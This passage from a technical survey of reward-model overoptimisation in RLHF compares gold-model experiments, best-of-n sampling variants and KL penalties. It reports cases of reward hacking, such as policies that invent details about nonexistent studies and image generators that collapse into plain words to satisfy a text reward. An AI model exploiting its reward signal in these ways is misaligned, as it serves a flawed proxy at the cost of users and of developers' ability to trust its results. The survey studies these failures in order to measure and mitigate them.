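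### When the gold reward levels off

In some experiments, the gold reward plateaus instead of falling. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, using the average score of two gold models from different families as the gold reward. They put proxy and gold rewards on a common scale and calculated the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward didn't match. By the end of training, this share was between 41% and 66%, but the gold reward had fallen by no more than 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty.

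A large unmatched share isn't in itself a sign of harm. With both rewards scaled to the same spread, independent normal noise would produce a share of about 29% if its variance equalled that of the true reward, and 50% if its variance were three times as large. But such noise would keep the share constant, and in one run the share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, so the proxy became a worse guide to the true reward as training went on.

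The stable average also hid large changes on questions that were rare in the evaluation data. Wang, Du and colleagues asked the policies about studies, laws and companies that don't exist. Policies trained against a Qwen-based proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Policies trained against a Llama-based proxy did so in 17% or 30% of cases, depending on the policy's model family, but left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. When both policy and proxy were Llama models, the share of factual questions answered correctly fell from 35% to 2%. Both proxies had 79.8% accuracy on held-out comparisons, so that accuracy did not predict how either would fail.

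### What a gold model leaves out

Gao, writing online as leogao, described three gaps between what people want and what a reward model scores highly. The model is less reliable on outputs unlike its training data, it doesn't capture even the training data perfectly, and the data don't always reflect what people intended. A gold-model experiment can measure the first two gaps but leaves out the third, which he thought was plausibly most of the difficulty in specifying the right objective.

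An example in the 2022 paper shows how far a gold model can be from human judgement. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" In best-of-10, the selected response is the usual answer, "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. In best-of-30,000, it is a sentence about potholes that damage passing vehicles, which most people would say is a worse answer, but its gold reward is slightly higher, at 0.55.

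Researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates real settings, where human preferences are too complex for the proxy to capture. But a large gold model may still share errors with the proxy, especially if both come from the same family. A policy that exploits a shared error raises both scores, so the experiment records an improvement. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings.

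Using several model families reduces this risk. On a sample of comparisons, the two gold models that Wang, Du and colleagues used agreed with each other 91% of the time, and judges from another family agreed with the gold reward about 86% of the time. This agreement is reassuring for typical outputs, but the models may disagree more often on the outputs that strong optimisation selects.

Researchers can also do without a gold model by splitting the human comparisons in half and training a separate scorer on each half. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an experiment that optimised a policy against one scorer and tested it with the other. This method exposes errors that come from the particular sample of comparisons, but not a rater bias that runs through all the comparisons, because both scorers will learn it.

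*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that comparing mean proxy and gold rewards misses disagreements among the highest-scoring outputs, which have more influence on further optimisation. It proposes putting the two rewards on a common scale and comparing their whole distributions. This could give earlier warning of a decline, but it would still rely on the gold model's scores being correct.

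### Tests with human raters

The fall also occurs when people judge the outputs. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using PPO with a range of KL penalties against an early version of their scorer. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers preferred the policy's summaries much less often than the scorer predicted, and eventually the scorer became anti-correlated with human preference.

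They also used human raters to test best-of-n up to n = 2,048. Quality peaked at a smaller n when they selected by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, than when they selected by a learned scorer, and the peak was much lower. Each doubling of the human comparisons used to train their scorers, from 8,000 up to 64,000, added only about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy therefore grew with the logarithm of the data, as in the experiments of Aouad and colleagues, though accuracy isn't the same as attainable gain.

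*AlpacaFarm* (2023) repeated the test on general instructions, using crowdworkers' preferences both to train the reward model and to judge the results. As PPO and best-of-n raised the proxy reward, the share of answers that people preferred to a fixed baseline model's rose and then fell. When the paper replaced the crowdworkers with language models, a varied pool of 13 simulated annotators with added random errors reproduced the fall. A single GPT-4 prompt did not, although it agreed with the human majority slightly more often than the pool did without the added errors (68% against 65%).

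The paper's explanation is that people label inconsistently, which makes the scorer worse. Human labels had a variance of 0.35 on the paper's measure, compared with 0.43 for the noisy pool and 0.1 for GPT-4. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a related result from the same work, in which best-of-n with 25% label noise began to do worse once n exceeded 16. Noise can't be the whole cause, since Gao and colleagues saw a decline even with perfectly consistent labels. In the GPT-4 version of the test, GPT-4 was both the labeller and the final judge, so any bias it passed on to the scorer would have counted as quality. Either way, an experiment that uses one consistent model as labeller and judge can miss a decline that people would notice.

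At very low pressure, human ratings allow more precise predictions. Choi and colleagues used sets of summaries, translations and other texts that several people had rated. In most of their tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy and the average of the others' as the true reward. They estimated A and B from 30% of the texts and predicted the gain on the rest. Predictions that included B had smaller errors than those using A alone. Separately, they trained a model and graded it with another reward model. The gain was only about half of what the formula predicts for the tilted policy at the same KL divergence. These experiments don't test whether the true reward eventually falls as pressure rises.

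Human ratings are imperfect too. In *AlpacaFarm*, crowdworkers preferred longer answers and rated a 7-billion-parameter PPO model above ChatGPT, which had been instructed to keep its answers short. Stiennon and colleagues found that adjusting for length lowered their policies' preference rates by about 5 percentage points.

No experiment has yet measured the 2022 curves with human raters in comparable detail. In *AlpacaFarm*, judging one policy on 805 instructions cost $242 and gave a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. At that rate, detecting a fall of two percentage points between two policies, with a margin of two standard errors, would take about 4,700 judgements of each policy and cost roughly $1,400 per policy. A curve covering ten policies would cost about $14,000. A large developer could easily afford that, but repeating it for every size of reward model and dataset would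 cost many times more.

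## Best-of-n sampling and its softened versions

Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of n outputs from the reference model. It needs no training, but every answer takes n generations. To avoid this, *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) trains a model to imitate the best-of-n policy, but finds that fine-tuning on the winning outputs alone brings only a marginal improvement.

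### How much pressure n applies

To find the KL divergence of best-of-n, replace each output's score with its rank u, the share of reference outputs that score lower. If no two draws ever tie, the ranks of reference outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The winner's rank is below u only if all n draws rank below u, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n · u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density. Since the average of ln u for the winner is −1/n, this gives

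KL = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula is only an upper bound when samples can tie. A language model can produce the same output twice, so the true divergence is smaller. The difference is negligible for long answers, which rarely repeat, but can be large for short ones. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, the divergence cannot exceed 4.61 nats, while the formula gives 5.91 for n = 1,000.

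The table compares best-of-n with the tilted policy when scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The last two columns describe the tilted policy that reaches the same average score as best-of-n.

| n | KL of best-of-n (nats) | Gain in average score | KL of matching tilted policy | Its β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.75 | 0.43 |
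| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 5.25 | 0.31 |

Best-of-n therefore drifts slightly further than it has to, by at most about 0.023 nats when scores are uniformly distributed. The table also shows that the pressure grows slowly with the number of draws. Going from 64 draws to 1,000 lowers the equivalent temperature only from 0.43 to 0.31, and matching β = 0.25 would take about 18,000 draws.

The winner's density also equals n · exp((n − 1) · ln u), so best-of-n is exactly a tilted policy with ln u as the score and n − 1 as the pressure. The covariance identity therefore still applies, and another draw helps as long as the true reward has a positive covariance with ln u among the current winners. Best-of-n uses only the ranks of the scores, so rescaling them has no effect, whereas it would change a policy tilted by the raw scores at a fixed β.

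### The winner's curse

In an auction, the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, and Khalaf and colleagues use the term for the same effect in best-of-n.

Suppose every output has a true reward of 0, and the scorer adds an independent error of +1 or −1 with equal probability. These errors average to 0, so the scorer is unbiased. If we draw four outputs and keep the one with the highest score, its error is −1 only if all four errors are −1, which has probability 1/16. The scorer therefore overrates the chosen output by 15/16 − 1/16 = 0.875 on average.

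The curse does no harm here, because all the outputs are equally good. It becomes harmful when the outputs with the largest positive errors are also worse than the ones they displace. In the earlier example with ordinary outputs (90%), good outputs (9.9%) and exploits (0.1%), exploits always win if they are in the pool. The average true reward of best-of-n is then

2 · 0.999ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ − 1

It starts at 0.10, peaks at 0.91 when n = 38, returns to zero near n = 693 and is −0.26 at n = 1,000.

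In the same example, the tilted policy reached a true reward of only 0.49 at its best temperature. Best-of-n does much better because it depends only on how the samples rank, while tilting increases the exploits' weight exponentially with their lead in score. The advantage disappears if the exploits score 1.01 instead of 2. Tilting at λ = 10 then reaches a true reward of about 0.98, while best-of-n still peaks at 0.91.

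### Soft best-of-n

Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, propose a version with an adjustable temperature. Draw n outputs as before, but instead of always returning the winner, return output i with probability

exp(λ · r̂(yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(λ · r̂(yⱼ))

At λ = 0, every draw is equally likely to be selected, so the result is the reference policy. The method approaches plain best-of-n as λ grows with n fixed, and the tilted policy at pressure λ as n grows with λ fixed.

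The number of draws caps the pressure because the method can only return an output that is in the pool. The chance of drawing output y at least once in n draws is at most n · π_ref(y), so no setting of λ can multiply an output's probability by more than n, and the KL divergence can't exceed ln n. Output C in the A, B, C example has a reference probability of 1%, so it appears in 47% of pools of 64. The tilted policy at β = 0.5 produces it 84% of the time, which soft best-of-64 can't match at any λ.

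This cap also protects against rare exploits. In the earlier example, the exploit had a one-in-a-billion chance of being sampled and a score of 1,000, and no temperature was useful. Best-of-64 would return that exploit at most 64 times in a billion and would still raise the ordinary scores by more than two standard deviations.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, put both limits into one bound. For scores between 0 and 1,

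KL(soft best-of-n ‖ π_ref) ≤ ln( n / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−λ)) )

The bound approaches ln n as λ grows and λ as n grows. For n = 64, it is 1.90 nats at λ = 2 and 4.14 nats at λ = 8. The bound can be very loose. With uniformly distributed scores, even the full tilted policy at λ = 2 has a divergence of only 0.15 nats.

The cap applies to each selection, so a developer who selects sentence by sentence can apply far more optimisation pressure. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues study an artificial case in which an output has independent parts and its score is their average score. If the parts are ten sentences, choosing the best of four versions of each produces a divergence of up to 6.4 nats and requires generating 40 sentences. Choosing among whole outputs would require about 1,600 outputs, or 16,000 sentences, to reach the same divergence.

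### How many draws the tilted policy needs

To measure how closely soft best-of-n approximates the tilted policy, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues prove that

KL(π_β ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ ln(1 + V/n)

where V is the variance of exp(λ · r̂) under the reference policy divided by the square of its mean. For scores between 0 and 1, they also give a bound that requires no knowledge of the score distribution, sinh²(λ/2)/n. (In their paper λ is the temperature, so their formula has 1/λ in its place.) It follows that the divergence is at most ε whenever λ ≤ ln(1 + 4nε). For ε = 0.1, this permits a pressure of 3.3 with 64 draws and 6.0 with 1,000.

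The general bound is pessimistic in ordinary cases because it has to cover cases where the top score is extremely rare. At λ = 10, it requires about 55,000 draws to guarantee a divergence of 0.1. If the scores are uniformly distributed, V is only 4.0, and the first bound guarantees the same divergence with about 40 draws.

The paper also claims that the 1/n rate can't be improved in general, but this appears to be wrong. For bounded scores, each output's probability differs from its target by an amount proportional to 1/n, and the KL divergence grows with the square of that difference. With two equally likely outputs, scores of 0 and 1, and λ = 1, direct calculation shows that doubling n from 2 to 4 cuts the divergence more than fourfold, from 0.030 to 0.0066.

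Approximating the tilted policy well is only useful if the tilted policy is a good target. In the example with exploits, softening best-of-1,000 to λ ≈ 3 raises the true reward from −0.26 to about 0.50, but best-of-38 without softening reaches 0.91. Using fewer draws reduces the chance of sampling rare outputs, whatever their scores, while lowering λ keeps small differences in score from getting too much weight.

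### When softening beats plain best-of-n

Aminian and colleagues analyse softening through *regret*, the amount by which a method's average true reward falls short of the best policy's. They rescale the true reward and the score so that both are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. Let C_r be one over the reference probability of the truly best outputs, and C_r̂ the same for the highest-scoring ones. Then

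regret ≤ √ε_λ · (√C_r̂ + √C_r) + √( 2 · ln(1 + (C_r̂ − 1)/n) ) + (ln C_r)/λ

ε_λ measures the scorer's error and equals (1/λ) · ln E[exp(λ · (r − r̂)²)], where the expectation is over reference outputs. Near λ = 0 it is the mean squared error. As λ grows, it gives more weight to the worst errors and approaches the largest squared error. The second term accounts for taking too few draws, and the third for optimising too gently.

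Plain best-of-n has no third term, but its first term contains the largest error, ε_∞. With unlimited draws, softening therefore has the smaller bound if

λ · (√ε_∞ − √ε_λ) ≥ (ln C_r) / (√C_r̂ + √C_r)

for some λ. This favours softening when a scorer is usually accurate but occasionally makes very large errors. If the scorer makes no errors, best-of-n has the smaller bound.

However, a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee smaller regret, and these bounds are often uninformative because they exceed 1, which regret can't do on this scale. For example, if the best and the highest-scoring outputs each have a reference probability of one in a million, the two square roots add up to 2,000, and the bound is below 1 only if √ε_λ is below 0.0005.

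The same paper's experiment provides more direct evidence. Aminian and colleagues drew up to 256 answers per prompt from a 1-billion-parameter model, using prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and had a language model judge harmlessness. With a weak scorer, plain best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening reduced the decline. But all the harmlessness scores with the weak scorer were between roughly 0.48 and 0.52, so softening mostly prevented a small loss. With a strong scorer, they rose from about 0.50 to above 0.80, so replacing the scorer helped far more than softening the selection.

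### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which has one setting to choose instead of the two in soft best-of-n. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many outputs and returns the highest-scoring one. On average, it generates μ + 1 outputs.

The Poisson distribution is useful here because averaging over its pool sizes gives an exponential function of the score. Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1. If the number of draws is Poisson with mean μ, the chance that none scores above u is exp(−μ(1 − u)). When there is at least one draw, the winner's density is proportional to exp(μu), which is exactly the tilted policy at pressure μ. The extra draw ensures there is always something to return, and changes the density slightly, to (1 + μu) · exp(μ(u − 1)).

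According to Khalaf and colleagues, Best-of-Poisson has at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than the tilted policy with the same average score. Their formulas give a gap below 0.001 nats for μ between 1 and 10. This is only a small improvement on plain best-of-n, whose gap is at most about 0.023 nats under the same assumption. The more practical advantage is that μ can take any positive value, so a developer can apply an optimisation pressure between those of best-of-1 and best-of-2.

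Khalaf and colleagues describe the method as a way to approximate RLHF without training, which is true if the RLHF run uses ranks as its scores. Converting scores to ranks makes any continuous score distribution uniform, but it also changes the policy that tilting produces, because ranks, like best-of-n, ignore how far one response outscores another.

### Finding the turning point with HedgeTune

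Each of these methods still needs a setting, and the score alone can't reveal the best one. HedgeTune, also from Khalaf and colleagues, chooses it from a set of outputs that have both a proxy score and a true reward. The procedure is:

1. Convert the proxy scores to ranks u between 0 and 1.
2. Write the derivative of the average true reward with respect to the setting. For best-of-n, this is the average of r · (1/n + ln u) among winners, which equals the covariance of r and ln u. For Best-of-Poisson, it is the average of r · (u − 1 + u/(μu + 1)).
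3. Estimate the derivative from the labelled outputs and search for the setting at which it is zero, rounding n to a whole number.

For soft best-of-n, the derivative is the covariance of r and u within a pool, averaged over many simulated pools. Khalaf and colleagues report that this version is numerically unstable and that their single-turn theorem doesn't cover it.

A simple test used a true reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is the output's score percentile, expressed as a fraction. Quality therefore rises until about the 92nd percentile and then drops to zero. With the highest possible true reward scaled to 1, the average for best-of-n rises from 0.19 at n = 1 to 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, then falls to 0.32 at n = 80. HedgeTune found the peak exactly.

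They also generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and reversed the scorer's ranking at the top. They defined the true reward as the chance of beating a random summary by a set margin. Even when they reversed only the top 5% of the ranking, soft best-of-n with the best λ outperformed plain best-of-n by about 10% from around n = 50.

A more realistic test used small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels flipped. When the gold reward rose and then fell, tuning n, μ or λ recovered a setting near the peak. When the reward model was misleading from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the reward model.

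That test had 12,600 outputs for each of 800 prompts, or about ten million. A gold model can label that many, but human raters can't. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger model as the judge for a one-time calibration, though that model may share errors with the scorer. The top ranks are hard to cover with a small labelled set, because 200 outputs for a prompt contain on average only 0.2 from the top 0.1%, where the winner of best-of-1,000 usually lies.

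Best-of-n doesn't need the search for a zero either. Once the outputs have labels, their ranks determine how often each would win at any n, so a developer can calculate the whole curve and take its highest point. This requires no extra labels and doesn't assume that the curve has only one peak.

### Coverage and the cost of a large n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any method of this kind could do with an imperfect scorer. They measure the scorer's quality by ε², its mean squared error on reference outputs. They also measure *coverage*, which for a target policy π* is

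C = E[ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ], averaged over outputs from π*

If π* always gives one particular answer and the reference policy gives it 1% of the time, C is 100. A high C means that the reference policy rarely produces what the target policy would. For any selection method and any C of at least 16, up to the largest value possible, Huang and colleagues prove that there is a case in which the method's true reward falls short of the target policy's by at least

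¼ · √(C · ε²)

With a typical error of 0.01 and C = 400, the unavoidable loss in such a case is 0.05. More computation can't reduce it, because the scorer doesn't contain the missing information.

A large n can make best-of-n perform worse, because a scorer with a small mean squared error can still make large errors on rare outputs. Suppose the scorer is perfect except on a fraction 1/n of reference outputs, which it overrates. It can overrate them by as much as ε√n without raising its mean squared error above ε². Best-of-n draws at least one such output about 63% of the time, and may return it instead of one that is better by nearly ε√n. For ε = 0.01, the expected loss can reach about 0.06 at n = 100 and 0.63 at n = 10,000. If n is too small, however, the draws may not include a good answer.

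Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n balances these two risks as well as any method could, provided that the *largest* ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) is bounded. It loses this guarantee if only the average ratio is bounded. The largest ratio can be much higher than the average. For example, if π* closely follows the reference policy except for 1% of its outputs, which it produces 10,000 times as often as the reference policy does, the average ratio is about 101 and the largest is 10,000.

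Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which is C − 1 for the chosen policy. Maximising the score minus this penalty gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, r̂(y) − c) / η

where η sets the strength of the penalty and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. An output's weight now grows in a straight line with its score instead of exponentially. In the example with exploits, the best η gives a true reward of 0.96, compared with 0.91 for best-of-n and 0.49 for exponential tilting, because an exploit's weight is only twice a good output's.

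The algorithm uses rejection sampling to sample from this policy, drawing candidates from π_ref and accepting each with a probability that depends on its weight. Extra draws make the approximation more accurate but don't add optimisation pressure, so performance doesn't get worse as n grows. With a suitable η, the regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, even if only the average ratio is bounded. In tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, best-of-n raised accuracy at first and then lowered it as n grew, while the new method kept its gains.

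The guarantee depends on η, whose ideal value depends on coverage and scoring error, and a developer seldom knows either. Huang and colleagues report that the method is robust to the choice of η in their experiments. But if η is close to zero, the policy concentrates on the highest scores just as the tilted policy does. With λ fixed, the pressure from soft best-of-n also levels off as n grows, so the method's advance is its gentler weighting of high scores.

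### Tempering the reference model as well

The formula π_ref(y)^α · exp(λ · r̂(y)), introduced earlier, adjusts trust in the reference policy as well as trust in the scorer. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino turn it into a sampling method and extend it to several models. They draw n candidates from π_ref and choose among them with probability proportional to

exp( (α − 1) · ln π_ref(y) + λ · r̂(y) )

The exponent is α − 1 because drawing the candidates from π_ref already contributes one factor of π_ref. Terms for more scorers or language models can be added, each with its own weight. Gradient ascent then fits all the weights to maximise the average true reward on a small labelled set. A weight may be negative, which makes a consistently misleading scorer useful.

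Their first test used multiple-choice science questions with images. The reference model answered 63.4% correctly when sampled and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. The researchers paired it with an artificial scorer whose accuracy they could set, calibrated α and λ on 200 questions and tested on 4,041 others. As the scorer got worse, the method gave its scores less weight and accuracy fell back towards the reference model's. When the scorer's accuracy dropped below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, a negative λ improved the results again. Fixing α at 1 and allowing only positive λ, which is essentially HedgeTune, ruled out this improvement.

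The second test used GSM8K and four small language models. One model generated up to 200 candidates, and all four rated them by average log-probability per token. The researchers again calibrated the weights on 200 questions. The table gives accuracy on the remaining 1,119, averaged over n from 20 to 200.

| Model generating candidates | One sample | Calibrated, sampled | Calibrated, top choice | Strongest best-of-n |
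|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 64.2% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 84.5% |

Calibration improved accuracy by one to three points over the strongest best-of-n baseline for every model except Phi. Much of the improvement for the two weakest models came from using Phi to choose among their answers, because Phi had by far the largest calibrated weight. A single sample from Phi was more accurate than any of the other three models' results. Always taking the top choice beat sampling in every row, so softening the final selection didn't help on this task.

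Neither experiment tests the scorer very hard. The science questions have at most five possible answers, so there are no rare outputs for optimisation to find, and Wang and colleagues stopped at 200 candidates on the maths problems.

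## What KL penalties and other divergence limits do in training

In best-of-n, the number of draws limits the optimisation pressure. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so developers often subtract a KL penalty from the score. The tilted policy is the exact optimum of that penalised objective, but a training run only moves towards it and may stop far from it.

### How the penalty enters a run

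A language model writes one token at a time, so an output's probability is a product of token probabilities, and its log-ratio to the reference policy is a sum:

ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) = Σ_t ln( π(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t) )

y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is everything before it, including the prompt. The classic method subtracts β times each token's log-ratio as the policy produces the token, then adds the scorer's rating at the end. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference policy gives it 0.2, the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.1 · ln 2, or about 0.07 points. If the probabilities are swapped, the policy gains about 0.07 points. The sum of the log-ratios, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is the KL divergence, so the average penalty is never negative.

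Other developers put the penalty into the training loss instead of the reward. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, explain that reasoning tasks often use this version because it avoids penalising long answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each output's reward with those of other outputs for the same prompt, replaces a token's log-ratio with

π_ref/π − ln(π_ref/π) − 1

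This has the same average over the policy's samples but is never negative. For the token above, it is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1, or 0.19.

Developers can keep the coefficient β fixed or adjust it during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. While an adjusted β is still changing, its current value is a poor indicator of how much optimisation pressure the policy has received.

### The penalty as early stopping

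An idealised run shows how a penalty relates to stopping early. Suppose each update multiplies an output's probability by exp(η · [r̂ − β · ln(π/π_ref)]) and renormalises, where η is a small step size. After n updates starting from π_ref, the policy is a tilted policy with pressure

λ_n = ( 1 − (1 − ηβ)ⁿ ) / β

Without a penalty, the pressure after n updates is ηn. With a penalty, if η = 0.1 and β = 0.5, ten updates bring the pressure to 0.80. The tilted policy for that β has a pressure of 2, and the run needs 59 updates to get within 5% of it. Eight updates without the penalty also reach 0.80 and give almost exactly the same policy as ten updates with it.

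In this idealisation, the penalty slows the policy down and determines where it converges, but every run passes through the same policies. A run that stops early ends at a pressure below 1/β, so β alone gives only an upper limit on the pressure. For example, if β = 0.01 and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the tilted policy would be 5,000 nats from the reference, so a run that ends at 20 nats has stopped far short of it.

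In real training, one set of weights determines the probabilities of all outputs for all prompts. An update that raises one probability therefore also changes others, and the policy drifts in ways that don't affect the score.

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in PPO, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping the run would have done, but didn't raise it at a given KL divergence. The penalised runs did reach a higher proxy reward at the same divergence, but because the gold reward was no higher, the extra proxy reward was error.

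The researchers warn that training settings may affect this result. PPO also has its own restraint, which discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version. This also slows the drift from the starting model, and the researchers could not explain why it seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. Because PPO's restraint was present both with and without the penalty, their comparison doesn't show what would happen with no restraint.

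### What the penalty preserves

The best argument for a penalty is that it can preserve qualities of the reference policy that the reward doesn't measure. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, call KL regularisation a prerequisite for a non-degenerate optimum. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, then without a penalty every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, including one that repeats a single answer word for word. With the penalty, the optimum is the tilted policy, which keeps the correct answers in the same proportions relative to one another as the reference policy. The paper also cites work suggesting that carefully designed KL-regularised objectives improve reasoning and the stability of training.

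Image generation provides some direct evidence. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for Flow-GRPO, which applies GRPO to the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One training reward measured whether an image contained the requested objects, and another measured whether it displayed the requested words legibly. A third, PickScore, is a learned model of human preferences. The last two columns give ratings from two learned scorers that were not used in training.

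| Training reward | KL penalty | Training reward reached | ImageReward | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 0.87 | 5.39 |
| Objects | No | 0.95 | 0.44 | 4.93 |
| Objects | Yes | 0.95 | 1.03 | 5.25 |
| Legible text | No | 0.93 | 0.58 | 5.13 |
| Legible text | Yes | 0.92 | 0.95 | 5.32 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 1.24 | 6.15 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 1.28 | 5.92 |

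For the object and text rewards, the penalty barely lowered the training reward and prevented most of the loss in general quality. These two rewards are narrow, so a policy can change much of an image without affecting them. For PickScore, which rates the whole image, the penalty made little difference. The table gives only final results, so an earlier checkpoint from an unpenalised run might have done as well.

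### Rewards from a checker

In mathematics and programming, a developer can often replace the learned scorer with a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs tests on the code. Such a program doesn't extrapolate from comparisons as a learned scorer does, so there is less reason to keep the policy near its reference. Some recent methods, including DAPO, a popular refinement of GRPO, therefore omit the penalty. Matrenok and colleagues say this allows larger shifts in the policy. DeepSeek-R1 kept a penalty with β = 0.001. For a reward of 0 or 1, the tilted policy at that temperature multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the penalty hardly restricts how far training can go.

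Performance can still decline late in such a run, and Huang, Wu and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty prevents this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its accuracy peaked on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. They then resumed training from that checkpoint, using it as the reference policy, with penalty coefficients (β) of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Without a penalty, accuracy began to fall at once. The three smaller penalties only delayed the fall. At β = 1, accuracy stayed stable but stopped improving. When they used the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated quickly.

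They call this over-optimisation, but it is closer to overfitting. The reward was the correctness of the answer in both training and validation, and accuracy rose on the training problems but fell on fresh ones. A faulty scorer didn't cause the fall, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a penalty protects against errors in a learned scorer.

Their explanation does apply more widely. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is an average over what the policy still produces, so it adds little penalty for outputs the policy has dropped. Suppose the reference policy uses two solution methods equally often. If the policy shifts to using one of them 99% of the time, the divergence is 0.64 nats. At 99.99% it is 0.69, and it can never exceed ln 2. At β = 0.1, the penalty for abandoning a method altogether is therefore 0.07 points, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The reverse divergence, KL(π_ref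 ‖ π), rises from 1.6 to 3.9 nats between the same two policies and has no upper limit. Huang, Wu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in their models, where larger penalties sharply reduced KL(π ‖ π_ref) but were much less effective at reducing KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The direction of the divergence is unlikely to be the whole cause, because they saw the decline with penalties in both directions. Their main experiments used the GRPO estimate given earlier, whose gradient for a token is (1 − π_ref/π) · ∇ ln π. Averaged over tokens from the current policy, this equals the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), which does penalise dropped alternatives. They saw the same decline when the penalty was half the squared log-ratio, whose average gradient is that of KL(π ‖ π_ref).

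To remedy this, they add one correct answer from the reference policy to each group of training samples and optimise a mixture of the two policies. In their experiments, this prevented the decline and allowed further improvement.

Matrenok and colleagues keep the penalty but vary its strength. They start from a different goal, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a prompt on which the optimised policy succeeds with probability p, the best policy is a tilted policy with temperature

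β / ( k · (1 − p)^(k−1) )

With β = 0.5 and k = 4, the temperature is 125 when p = 0.9 and 0.17 when p = 0.1. The easy prompt therefore receives almost no pressure and the hard one receives more than usual, which discourages the policy from concentrating on answers it already finds easily. The derivation assumes the reward is right. If a checker occasionally passes wrong answers, those answers make up the largest share of passes on prompts the policy rarely solves, and the formula puts most of the pressure on those prompts.

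### A moving reference

Long training runs often replace the reference policy with a more recent one. Each replacement builds the pressure applied so far into the new reference. Zhu and colleagues work this out for diffusion models, the type of image generator they study, and the algebra is the same for text. If the scorer stays fixed and each round reaches its optimum, round k multiplies the previous policy by exp(r̂/β), and the result is

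π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( k · r̂(y) / β )

If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, k rounds at temperature β amount to one round at β/k. The paper calls β an inverse temperature, but its formula uses it as a temperature. With normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1, each round at β = 1 moves the policy 0.5 nats from its current reference. After four rounds the policy is 8 nats from the original reference, but a developer who measured drift only against the latest reference would see 0.5 nats each time.

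A round usually ends before reaching its optimum, and many methods set the reference policy to a running average of recent policies. Both slow the accumulation but don't stop it.

A second penalty, with coefficient β₀, can tie the policy to the original reference. If the pressure is λ before a round, then afterwards it is

(βλ + 1) / (β + β₀)

which settles at 1/β₀ however many rounds follow. With β = 1 and β₀ = 0.1, the pressure is 3.2 after four rounds and approaches 10. The penalty to the original reference therefore sets the long-run temperature, and the penalty to the moving reference determines only how quickly the policy gets there.

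Zhu and colleagues use a fixed anchor of this kind. In ablations where they rewarded legible text and updated the reference quickly, the reward rose faster, but the divergence from the original model became large and unstable. The images collapsed into plain words on flat backgrounds, which satisfied the reward. DiffusionNFT, another method with a moving reference, reached 97% text accuracy, but its ImageReward fell from the starting model's 0.87 to −0.81. Zhu and colleagues' method reached 92% text accuracy and kept ImageReward at 0.87. The two methods differ in other ways, so the anchor may not account for the whole difference.

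### DPO and its implicit scorer

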